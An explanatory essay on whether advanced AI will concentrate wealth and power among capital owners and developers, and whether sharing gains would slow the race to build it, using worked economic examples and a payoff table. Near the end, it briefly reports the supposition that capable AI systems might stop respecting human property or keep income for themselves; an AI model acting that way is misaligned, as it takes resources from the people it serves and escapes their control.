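# Concentration of wealth and power from advanced AI, and whether sharing the gains would slow the race to build it

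## What is being divided, and what is meant by a race

For economists, advanced artificial intelligence means systems that can do much of the work people are now paid to do, possibly including research to improve AI. The most capable models are built by a few companies, called developers, among which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are some of the best known. If their systems take over a large part of an economy's work, who will receive the income? Would dividing that income more widely change how fast developers and governments advance the technology, and how much care they take?

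Economists have argued since the early factories about whether new technology concentrates wealth and power. Whether sharing the gains from advanced AI would slow the race to build it is a newer question. It is based on the idea that people hurry partly because of what the winner gets, so dividing the gains differently might change the pace.

### Wages, returns and rent

National income reaches people either as pay for work, which economists call the labour share, or as income from owning things, the capital share. Part of the capital share is the normal return, the minimum investors need before they will put money into a machine or a data centre. The rest is economic rent, a term for any income above what was needed to bring about the work or investment. The owner of a city-centre plot earns rent because nobody can create more land there. A company earns rent while it sells something its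 rivals cannot match, and loses it when they catch up.

In a hypothetical economy, annual output is 100, buildings and machines are worth 300, and investors require a 10 percent annual return on them. AI then raises output to 125 and the value of the buildings and machines to 350, while total wages stay the same.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 (60%) | 60 (48%) |
| Normal return on capital | 30 (30%) | 35 (28%) |
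| Economic rent | 10 (10%) | 30 (24%) |
| Total output | 100 | 125 |

Total pay has not fallen, but the labour share has dropped by 12 points, and the normal return has also shrunk as a share of output. Nearly all the new income is rent, which goes to whoever owns what rivals cannot copy.

Something like this has already happened in the United States. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, estimated the normal return by multiplying the value of the capital stock by the rate of return that investors required. (He uses "capital share" for this part alone and calls the remainder pure profits.) Between 1984 and 2014, the shares of labour and of normal returns each fell by around 7 percentage points, while pure profits gained about 13.5, according to Equitable Growth's *Lack of market competition, rising profits*. The least certain part of any such estimate is the required rate,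 which nobody observes directly. In the invented economy, raising the required rate from 10 to 12 percent would move 7 of the 30 in rent into normal return.

The distinction matters for policy because a government can, in principle, tax or share out rent without losing the investment that produced it. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz apply the idea to AI, using "innovator rents" to mean what innovators earn above the cost of innovating. According to the summary *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, they expect such rents wherever entry into innovation is not fully open.

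However, a developer that spends 10 on a one-in-five chance of success needs a payoff of 50 to break even on average. Looked at alone, the winner appears to earn 40 of rent, but the average rent across winners and losers is zero. Taking that 40 away would discourage the next attempt, which is a drawback for anyone who wants more AI investment and perhaps the goal for anyone who wants less.

Large AI rents are also far from certain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a world in which foreign owners collect an AI rent of about an eighth of a country's output, but it openly assumes that rent rather than estimating it. The leading developers were losing money when the paper came out, and competition could reduce or eliminate any profit margin.

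### Who gets paid, and how

Developers sell subscriptions to individuals and charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. They keep what remains after paying for staff and computing power. The money for computing power goes to cloud companies, which rent out data centres, and some of it passes on to chip firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft earns that money as long as OpenAI can pay its bills, even if OpenAI never makes a profit.

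Investors collect dividends or sell their shares for more than they paid. Share prices depend on the profits that buyers expect, so an investor can grow very rich years before the developer earns steady profits. Wealth can therefore become concentrated well before this appears in income statistics.

How much tax a government collects depends on the form income takes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) splits output into wages, normal capital income and AI rents, each with its own tax rate. When income shifts from normal capital income to rents, revenue changes by the difference between the two rates times the amount that shifts. If a government takes 25 percent of normal capital income but manages to collect only 15 percent of rents, it receives 4.5 on the 30 of rent in the example, instead of the 7.5 it would have received at the higher rate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly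 rich countries, points out in *Artificial Intelligence markets* that countries with no strong AI industry of their own can still become more productive by using AI, but would capture only a limited share of the rents from developing it.

Businesses that use AI gain if their costs fall faster than their prices. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect much of the money to go to these businesses and to the chip makers. They reason that a customer can switch from one developer's model to another's by changing a setting, but nobody can quickly find an alternative to TSMC.

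Users gain from AI through consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay for it. To measure this, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. The researchers used the refusals at each price to estimate an average valuation, then multiplied it by the number of users. On the web page that updates the surveys, *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen puts the total for the United States at $183 billion a year as of July 2026. The figure is rough because the offers were hypothetical. Unlike wages, consumer surplus cannot be spent, so a person who loses a job to AI cannot use it to pay the rent.

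### A race between two developers

Most competition between companies is harmless or beneficial. In arguments about AI, "race" has the narrower meaning of competition in which each side goes faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if its rivals held back too. By this definition, two developers are not racing if each would go just as fast without a rival.

The model in Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, supplies the ingredients for a simple version. There is a prize, which the winner gets and the others do not. There is also a value that every developer keeps as long as no catastrophe happens, win or lose. And a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the stakes of all of them. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, each developer's expected payoff is

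(chance of no catastrophe) × (chance of winning × prize + value kept in any case).

The following numbers are invented. The prize is 60 and the value kept in any case is 20. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 percent if both developers hold back, 70 percent if one speeds up and 50 percent if both do. If both go at the same speed, each wins half the time; otherwise the faster one wins.

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
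|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 45, B 45 | A 14, B 56 |
| A speeds up | A 56, B 14 | A 25, B 25 |

If B holds back, A gets 45 by holding back and 56 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 14 by holding back and 25 by speeding up. A therefore does better by speeding up in both cases, and so does B, whose position is identical. Both speed up and get 25 each, when they could have had 45 each by holding back. A promise by A to go slowly does not help, because B could still speed up and get 56, and A, knowing this, has good reason to break the promise. Gan reaches the same result for a voluntary pledge in the full model. A common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every developer at once, rules out the other three outcomes, so both hold back.

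The payoffs here are only the developers' own. Everyone else would also suffer in a catastrophe and might also gain from having better AI sooner, so the pace that is best for the two companies together may not be best for the world.

Now suppose that the winner must hand a third of the prize, 20 out of 60, to the loser.

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 45, B 45 | A 28, B 42 |
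| A speeds up | A 42, B 28 | A 25, B 25 |

The payoffs are unchanged when both developers choose the same speed, because each wins half the time and so on average pays out as much as it receives. When one is fast and the other slow, the fast developer's payoff drops from 56 to 42 and the slow one's rises from 14 to 28. Each developer now does better by holding back whatever its rival does (45 against 42 if the rival is slow, and 28 against 25 if the rival is fast), so the race stops without anyone forbidding it. With these numbers, this happens once the loser's share reaches about 26 percent of the prize.

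This example contains the whole argument for sharing as a way to slow the race, and the argument depends on the money going to the rival. If the winner gives part of the prize to the general public instead, the loser still ends up with 14, and the only effect is to make the prize smaller. The developers then keep racing unless the winner gives away at least 44 of the 60, nearly three-quarters. Giving that much away might be excellent for the public, but it is a much less efficient way to slow two developers than sharing with the rival.

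The loser also has to believe it will be paid. A developer that sees only an even chance of getting its 20 will count it as 10, which makes holding back against a fast rival worth 21, less than the 25 from speeding up. Money must also be able to compensate for losing. Suppose the loser suffers a further harm worth 20 that the prize money does not cover, such as a loss of independence or military security. The transfer then only cancels the harm, so the slow developer is back at 14 and speeding up is again the better choice. This case matters most when A and B are states.

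### Sharing income, ownership and control

"Sharing the gains" can mean sharing income or sharing ownership, and Microsoft has both kinds of share in OpenAI's gains. Under the terms that OpenAI published in April 2026, it pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft is also a major shareholder. Its ownership has no end date or cap, and it gains value whenever buyers expect more profit.

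Control, by contrast, means a say in what a developer builds, how fast, and who may use it. Shares often carry votes, but a company can issue shares without them. A public fund that held only non-voting shares could pay every citizen a dividend while its managers had no influence over the company's decisions. A safety inspector with the legal power to stop a training run would have plenty of control but no income from it.

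Two terms from the debate over international AI policy cover most of what could be divided. Benefit-sharing means passing on money, services or access without changing who holds power. Power-sharing means giving others votes, control or capabilities that change who can make decisions or coerce others. A cash grant to another country is benefit-sharing, and so is cheap access to a model over the internet, which the provider can cut off at any time. Handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is closer to power-sharing, because the recipient can run the model for its own purposes and nobody can take it back.

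The line between benefit-sharing and power-sharing is blurred. A very large payment that the giver cannot revoke gives the recipient power. Usage also differs. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis use "benefit sharing" for transfers of financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources for developing them. Those resources include computing power and technical know-how, and a country that receives enough of them can build its own advanced AI, so in the stricter vocabulary some of this is power-sharing. Clare, Manning and Dennis also warn that sharing can make the recipient dependent on the giver, which then gains influence.

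The payoff table shows why the distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing matters for racing. Benefit-sharing can add to the loser's income. But if the loser fears being at the winner's mercy, only power-sharing addresses that fear, and it requires far more of the winner.

### The positions

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, holds that by default less income will go to workers and more to the owners of capital. Those who trust competition expect rivalry between developers to pass most of the gains on to users and other businesses. Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that the industry is highly innovative despite having few firms, so a little market power might even do some good. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also consider politics, and discuss how concentration in the AI market could lead to an unprecedented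 accumulation of power.

Supporters of sharing argue that a developer or state has less reason to hurry if it is assured a decent outcome even if it loses the race. Clare and colleagues list making "losing" less bad among the motives for sharing AI's benefits between countries. Opponents answer that the racers mostly want power or security, that nobody can make a winner keep its promise to share, or that a guaranteed share would tempt new racers to enter.

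## The view that AI will concentrate income among owners of capital

As long as businesses need both labor and capital, wages spread a large part of national income across the population, because almost everyone can work and there is a limit to how much work one person can do. Capital can become much more concentrated, because a family can keep accumulating it for generations. Once a machine can do a worker's tasks, employers will eventually not pay much more for the work than the machine would cost. Income then moves from wages towards the owners of the machines, who are a much smaller group than the people able to work.

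In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) start from this view and expect a narrow group to capture most of the gains unless governments redistribute them. They compare inequality in capital ownership and in income using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Both figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcast host that prompted much of the recent debate.

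Economists mostly dispute one step of this argument, that more capital means a larger share of income for its owners. Each machine earns less as owners add more of them, so the owners' share may not rise.

### What the elasticity of substitution decides

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily capital replaces labour in production. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using machines, companies use 2 percent more machines per worker when the elasticity is 2, and half a percent more when it is 0.5.

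Economists often describe production with a formula in which this elasticity stays constant. Write Y for output, K for capital, L for labour, σ for the elasticity, and a for a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital:

Y = [a × K^s + (1 − a) × L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is (1 − a) × (Y/L)^(1/σ). Multiplying the wage by L and dividing by Y gives the labour share, (1 − a) × (L/Y)^s. The same steps give a capital share of a × (K/Y)^s. Dividing the second expression by the first gets rid of Y:

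capital share ÷ labour share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^s

When the elasticity is above one, s is positive, and more capital per worker raises the capital share. When it is below one, s is negative and the capital share falls. (At exactly one the shares never change.)

Suppose labour starts with 60 percent of income, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 2, s is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to about 2.1, and labour's share falls to 1/3.1, or 32 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, s is −1, so the ratio is divided by ten, to 0.067, and labour's share rises to 94 percent.

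| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital per worker × 10** | | |
| Labour share | 94% | 32% |
| Wage, compared with the start | × 2.4 | × 1.9 |
| Total income of capital owners | × 0.24 | × 5.9 |
| **Capital per worker × 100** | | |
| Labour share | 99% | 13% |
| Wage, compared with the start | × 2.7 | × 4.6 |
| Total income of capital owners | × 0.03 | × 46 |

With the low elasticity, the owners have ten times as much capital and earn a quarter of what they did before. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of wells in a desert. Each owner gets richer by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less.

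Wages rise in every case in the table. After the hundredfold increase, they are higher with the elasticity of 2, even though labour's share has dropped to 13 percent. So a forecast that income will concentrate does not imply that workers will get poorer. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, similarly finds that fully automating production robustly lowers the labour share but could raise or lower wages.

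### Why past estimates may not apply

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) relied on a high elasticity to argue that capital accumulation by the rich tends to widen inequality. Most economists disagreed. Rognlie (2016) called the elasticities the book's argument required "empirically improbable" and found that scarcity and the rising cost of housing fitted the data better.

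Trammell and Patel agree with the critics about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports a low elasticity, at least for the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which makes sense if labour limits production. On this evidence, accumulation by the rich used to correct itself, because it lowered the return on capital and raised wages.

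Trammell and Patel forecast a different result for AI because machines that can operate other machines would let new capital be used without more workers. An extra hammer is of little use to someone whose hands are already full, but an extra robot can work on its own. The old estimates come from economies in which nearly every machine needed people at some point, so they are weak evidence about an economy in which machines need no people. Trammell and Patel also have no data from such an economy to support their forecast.

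Growiec and colleagues are more exact about what has to change. In their model, production needs both physical capital and instructions for using it, which can come from people or from AI. Physical capital and instructions never replace each other easily, but how easily AI replaces people in giving the instructions may change.

If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, workers move into the tasks it cannot do. Those tasks then limit the whole economy's growth, and pay for them rises. AI's share of income rises for a while, perhaps a long while, then falls towards zero, and inequality returns towards its earlier level. The labour share falls to zero only if AI can do every essential task, so the last few percent of automation affects that share more than all the automation before it.

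In the model, the share of income going to AI software also falls towards zero, even under full automation, which counts against the idea that AI developers will end up with everything. Software can spread to all the available hardware, so chips and robots are scarce instead, and the income share of physical capital rises towards 100 percent. Developers might still do extremely well before that point. But Growiec and colleagues leave market power out of the model and assume only that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output.

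### Korinek's scenarios to 2030

Anton Korinek has worked on this question for years. His *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts inequality first among eight challenges for economic policy. His most recent model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), gives numerical estimates of how different speeds of automation would affect the US economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Korinek is now an economist at Anthropic, which sells AI.

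In this model, labour's share of income can fall even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5, which means tasks are hard to swap for one another. This is because AI can fully replace the worker within a task. All the wages for that task then go to capital, even if the switch saves very little. Labour regains some income because the tasks people still do become relatively expensive and buyers cannot easily avoid them. New tasks for people can also offset part of the loss.

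The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI does. The figures below come from the paper and from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI does | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

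In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent and output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Total pay is therefore about the same as without AI (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99), while total income from capital is roughly 80 percent higher (1.32 × 55/40 = 1.82). Wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher.

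How much workers gain depends partly on how fast investors can add capital. In the substantial scenario, average wages would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI if investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the usual return. Korinek and colleagues assume a slower response, so capital becomes scarce, its return rises, and the wage gain is 1.9 percent. In standard models this scarcity is temporary, and the return on capital falls back to its earlier level. Labour's share of income can still stay lower, because production uses more capital.

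Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median expectations were close to the substantial scenario, though that is evidence about public opinion more than about AI. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would widen the range of threatened jobs. It assumes competitive markets, so the fall to 45 percent is what automation alone would cause, without any economic rent. It also does not cover who owns the capital.

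### What this means for the top 1 percent

The effect of a higher capital share on inequality depends on who owns capital. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households held 54 percent of households' publicly traded shares in 2023. The next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the poorer half of the country held 1 percent.

The rough calculation below assumes that the top 1 percent earn 10 percent of all wages. If capital income were distributed in the same way as share ownership, they would receive 54 percent of it. That figure is too high for capital as a whole because houses are more widely owned than shares, so the right-hand column uses an invented figure of 30 percent.

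| Labour share | Top 1 percent's share of income, if they own 54% of capital | If they own 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 18% |
| 45% | 34% | 21% |
| 32% | 40% | 24% |
| 13% | 48% | 27% |

Trammell and Patel would consider the 54 percent column the better guide to an automated economy. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house doesn't help build chips or robots. Company shares should gain much more value than houses.

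In both columns, the top 1 percent's share of income cannot exceed the share of capital they already own unless ownership becomes more concentrated.

### Why ownership might concentrate further

Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for income would settle at about 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising instead of settling, because the rich tend to save more and earn better returns.

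High returns on capital would concentrate wealth much faster. Suppose two families have equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90 percent of its returns while the other reinvests 50 percent. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the thriftier family is 1.8 times as rich as the other after thirty years. If capital earns 20 percent, it is 8 times as rich. Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5 percent. Today someone who starts with nothing can catch up a little by working and saving, but that would no longer be possible once nobody needed their work.

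Small savers also have trouble investing in the companies that grow fastest. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise largely to secret technology, which makes a company hard for outsiders to value. Savers have some indirect access, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Anyone can invest once a developer lists its shares, but by then its early investors have usually gained from years of very fast growth.

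The cost of training adds to the concentration. If a model costs $10 billion to train, a developer with 100 million customers needs $100 from each to recover the money, while one with 10 million customers needs $1,000. Growiec and colleagues use these costs to explain why a handful of developers dominate the market. They add that the best product can spread very fast because a company can copy finished software onto new hardware almost instantly. This is a good argument that there will be few developers, but it doesn't show that they will be rich, because two developers with similar models might compete the price down until neither recovers its $10 billion.

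A chip shortage benefits whoever already owns chips. A developer with an excellent model but no computing power cannot serve customers without paying data centre owners whatever they ask. In ordinary markets such a shortage ends when manufacturers catch up, but in Growiec and colleagues' model of full automation they never fully catch up, because software keeps improving faster than anyone can build hardware.

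### Whether AI research could make a lead last

Some people think a leading developer could keep earning profits above the competitive level once AI does much of the research that improves AI, because the developer with the best system would also have the best researchers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, though its subject is the pace of technology in general, not the lead of any one company. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the paper estimates that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once the two amounts are comparable, overall research effort should therefore grow much faster than before.

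Faster progress makes a lead of any given length more valuable. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A rival six months behind would still match the leader's current model in six months, but by then the leader's product might be far better.

The leader can pull further ahead only if the feedback strengthens itself. Korinek and colleagues use a standard model of research in which new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate. In their calibration, each 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35 percent, so doubling research effort raises the stock by about 27 percent.

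Suppose AI research worked like this, and AI that was 27 percent better did 27 percent more research. The next round would then bring an improvement of 9 percent and the one after that 3 percent, with later gains shrinking towards zero because the figure of 0.35 is below 1. If it were above 1, say 1.2, each round would bring a larger improvement than the last, and a developer slightly ahead would pull away from a rival with the same computing power.

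The figure of 0.35 is for research across the whole economy, and the figure for AI research could be quite different. Korinek and colleagues find that even in the extreme scenario, faster innovation adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks slow research. However, they call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound". Even with strong feedback, rivals could shorten a lead by copying methods or hiring the people who know them. On this evidence, a lasting lead from AI research is possible but far from established.

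### Rich and poor countries

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers and could make them much more productive by importing equipment and know-how. If robots can do the work, investors have little reason to build factories where labour is cheap. Trammell and Patel expect that countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to how much capital per person each country started with. A country with a tenth of another's capital per person would have about a tenth of its income per person and no obvious way to catch up.

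Only a few countries could live off natural resources, because these resources earn around 5 percent of world income and foreigners own much of the supply in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Poor countries would still benefit from using AI, as the OECD expects, so they could fall further behind rich countries without getting poorer.

In Growiec and colleagues' model, when foreigners own a country's capital and AI, the income from these assets goes abroad. The country then has fewer rich people and lower measured inequality, but its total income also falls. A government that tracked only domestic inequality could wrongly conclude that the gains from AI were being shared fairly at home, when they were actually going abroad.

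### The replies to Trammell and Patel

The most detailed economic reply is Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). Albrecht finds it plausible that AI would raise the capital share, but argues that it would reach 100 percent only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital kept growing forever. For capital to keep growing, its return must always cover the cost of replacing old equipment plus whatever savers demand for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, the return has to stay above 33 percent no matter how much hardware exists. If it ever drops below that, accumulation stops, with the capital share at perhaps 70 or 80 percent.

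The worked example with an elasticity of 2 has this problem. Korinek and colleagues start with capital earning 11.5 percent a year, of which 5 points cover wear and tear. With those figures, a tenfold increase in capital per worker would lower the return to 6.8 percent. A hundredfold increase would lower it to 5.3 percent, or 0.3 percent after wear and tear, which is too little for anyone to invest. So easier substitution alone would not bring the labour share near 13 percent. AI would also have to make capital much more productive, which is what Trammell and Patel expect when they predict very high returns.

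Chips lose value quickly because next year's are better for the money, but this also benefits investors, who get more computing power for each dollar when they replace them. Albrecht's argument is strong against the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero, but much weaker against the general view that income will concentrate. Even with a capital share of 70 percent, the top 1 percent in the earlier calculation would receive about 41 percent of income if they owned 54 percent of capital.

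Another reply is that people will always want some things from other people. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell accepts that the original argument needs to account for this. People value a concert partly because humans are playing, so a robot that plays as well is no replacement. If people spent half their income on such things and all of it went to the performers, labour's share of income could not fall below half. How concentrated income becomes therefore depends heavily on whether people spend a larger or smaller share of their income on human work as they get richer. It also depends on which humans they pay, since a few stars could receive most of the money.

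The economist Tom Holden objects that inequality in consumption matters, not inequality in ownership. The blogger thezvi reports this objection in *Dos Capital* and partly agrees. He sees no great injustice in one person owning a galaxy if everybody else lives extremely well. But he takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into power, which a comparison of consumption would miss.

He objects mainly to the assumption that people would still own the capital. If AI systems can do everything better than people, including investing, he sees little reason to expect them to keep respecting human property. Trammell and Patel do not argue for the assumption that people would keep their capital, although a forecast of which families will be richest in a century depends on it. Growiec and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems would keep some income for themselves. In their model,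 this affects people in the same way as income paid to foreign owners. Inequality among people may fall, but only because they have less to divide.

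## The view that competition will spread the gains, and what the figures show

Owning AI makes a developer rich only if it can charge more than the AI costs to run. People who expect competition to spread the gains think developers will rarely manage this for long. If two developers sell similar models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they keep cutting prices until they are close to the running cost. Users then keep most of the value. On this view, AI could do a large part of the economy's work without making its developers especially rich. Workers would gain from cheaper goods and from higher pay for the work AI still cannot do.

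### How much innovators kept in the past

The historical benchmark is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate, in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), of the profits that American firms earn by keeping some of the value of their own innovations. He concluded that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of what society gained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing an earlier version of his work, put the fraction at around 3 percent for the major technologies of the second half of the twentieth century.

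A hypothetical example shows how the inventor's share of the gains can be so small. A new method permanently lowers the cost of making a product from $10 to $6. The inventor charges $9 in the first year, and imitators push the price down to $8 in the second year, $7 in the third and $6 after that. On a buyer who takes one unit a year, the inventor makes a profit of $3, then $2, then $1, or $6 in total. Over thirty years the method saves $120 on those units, so the inventor keeps 5 percent of the savings. If imitators had never arrived and the price had stayed at $9, the inventor would have kept 75 percent.

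The benchmark applies to AI only if rivals can copy it about as fast as they copied earlier inventions. Even a small fraction of an enormous value can be a very large sum. The benchmark also excludes what firms earn from market power unrelated to inventing, so Nordhaus's estimate can be right even though Barkai finds a large rise in pure profits.

### Work that AI cannot do

The hopeful view of wages depends on tasks that only people can do. In a simple example, a legal case takes a lawyer ten hours of drafting and ten hours of talking to the client, at $100 an hour. If AI does the drafting for $10, the cost of the case falls from $2,000 to $1,010. The lawyer still receives $1,000 of that, and only about 1 percent pays for the AI, even though it does half the work.

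Lawyers' pay depends on how many more cases people bring at the lower price. If the number doubles, lawyers work as many hours as before. If it more than doubles, law firms have to compete for lawyers, and pay rises. If it grows by only half, firms need a quarter fewer hours, and pay probably falls.

Growiec and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole economy in which AI remains a tool that people direct. In their model, workers' share of income settles at a constant level in the long run, however much AI improves, while AI's share shrinks towards zero. Under those assumptions, income does not shift permanently from workers to the owners of AI.

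The workers who gain may not be the ones who lost work, though. If clients will only talk to a lawyer with twenty years' experience, the experienced lawyers get the higher pay and the beginners who used to do the drafting get nothing.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. One reason is that a developer with more customers can spread the cost of training across them. More customers also produce more data, which might improve the model and attract still more customers.

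Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Their argument covers only general-purpose models, not chips or cloud computing, and depends on several assumptions.

One reason to expect competition is that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. If training costs F and each answer costs c, one firm can supply Q answers for F + cQ, while two firms need 2F + cQ. On this formula a second developer always wastes F, but how much that matters depends on how large F is compared with what customers spend. Goldstein and Salib give rough figures for OpenAI: about $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion a year to run its models, and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. The roughly $8 billion left after running costs would pay for eight such training runs.

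The comparison looks less reassuring once other spending is included. The leading developers were making large losses when the essay came out, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to heavy investment in research and growth. A developer that must repeat this investment every year to stay near the front has a fixed cost far above the price of one training run.

Goldstein and Salib's argument also requires that rivals can catch up cheaply. They observe that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have consistently trailed the best models by about six months. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. That is too slow to make a six-month-old model cheap to match, since matching a $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million. In their main example, OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, released in March 2023, and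 in late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million. Critics point out that the $5 million excludes research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes it too, and that others can now repeat the training without repeating the research.

Followers can save much more by accepting a slightly worse model. Large gains in capability take enormous increases in computing power, so a developer that spends a tenth as much gives up relatively little quality. The difference hardly matters for drafting a letter. But Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may bid and negotiate directly against each other. A slightly better agent might win most of these contests, and customers would pay a lot for it. So although fast followers keep adequate models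 cheap, the best ones may still be expensive.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less now because developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones. They say progress then depends on engineers building good problems, which doesn't require hundreds of millions of users. They accept that data from use could matter again, for example if a model had to learn an electrician's job by directing a person on site. Sharp and colleagues take that possibility more seriously and describe a loop in which dominant firms use private data to build better agents, which bring in more users and more data.

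The last condition is that customers see real differences between models, so that no single one suits everybody. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly tests this. Users had 2.6 AI products on average, but those with several did not value AI detectably more than those with one, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. That suggests most people could switch without losing much, which would weaken the claim that products differ but help price competition, since it works best when products are similar.

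The case that no company will hold a permanent monopoly in AI models looks fairly strong. Google invented the design behind today's language models in 2017 and had far more money and computing power than its challengers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. According to Goldstein and Salib, within two or three years OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI could each plausibly claim the best model at some point. Barnett (2026) also finds that large platforms face significant competition from each other and from specialised developers.

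The lead changes hands, but only among four companies. If their models are always about six months ahead of the free ones, these companies always have something to sell at a premium, even though the premium on any particular model soon disappears.

### Large revenues and small profits

Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies are huge but not very profitable. World output grows by 10 percent a year, from $110 trillion to $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy and each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, about what a grocery store earns, so each earns $100 billion in profit. Goldstein and Salib think wealth might then be more equal than it is today, though they present this scenario as one plausible outcome among many.

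The 1 percent margin is an assumption. With a margin of 30 percent, the four companies would together earn $12 trillion, which is more than a tenth of today's world output but under 2 percent of output in that future. Applying Nordhaus's 3 percent to the whole increase in output gives innovators about $17 trillion a year. This estimate is crude, because not all the growth would come from AI and his figure covers an innovation's whole life. Still, it is about forty times the profit in Goldstein and Salib's sketch, so the historical benchmark is compatible with much larger fortunes than they imagine.

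The sketch also leaves open who receives the other 99 percent of the companies' revenue. Most of it pays for energy and computing power, so it goes to the owners of power plants, data centres and chip firms. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the surplus. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib go further and see a good chance that the returns from automating work will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. They add that this is not guaranteed and depends on conditions in several markets.

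### What has happened to prices

AI prices have fallen fast, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the price of the cheapest model able to match GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other levels of performance, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The fastest falls came near the end of that period, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

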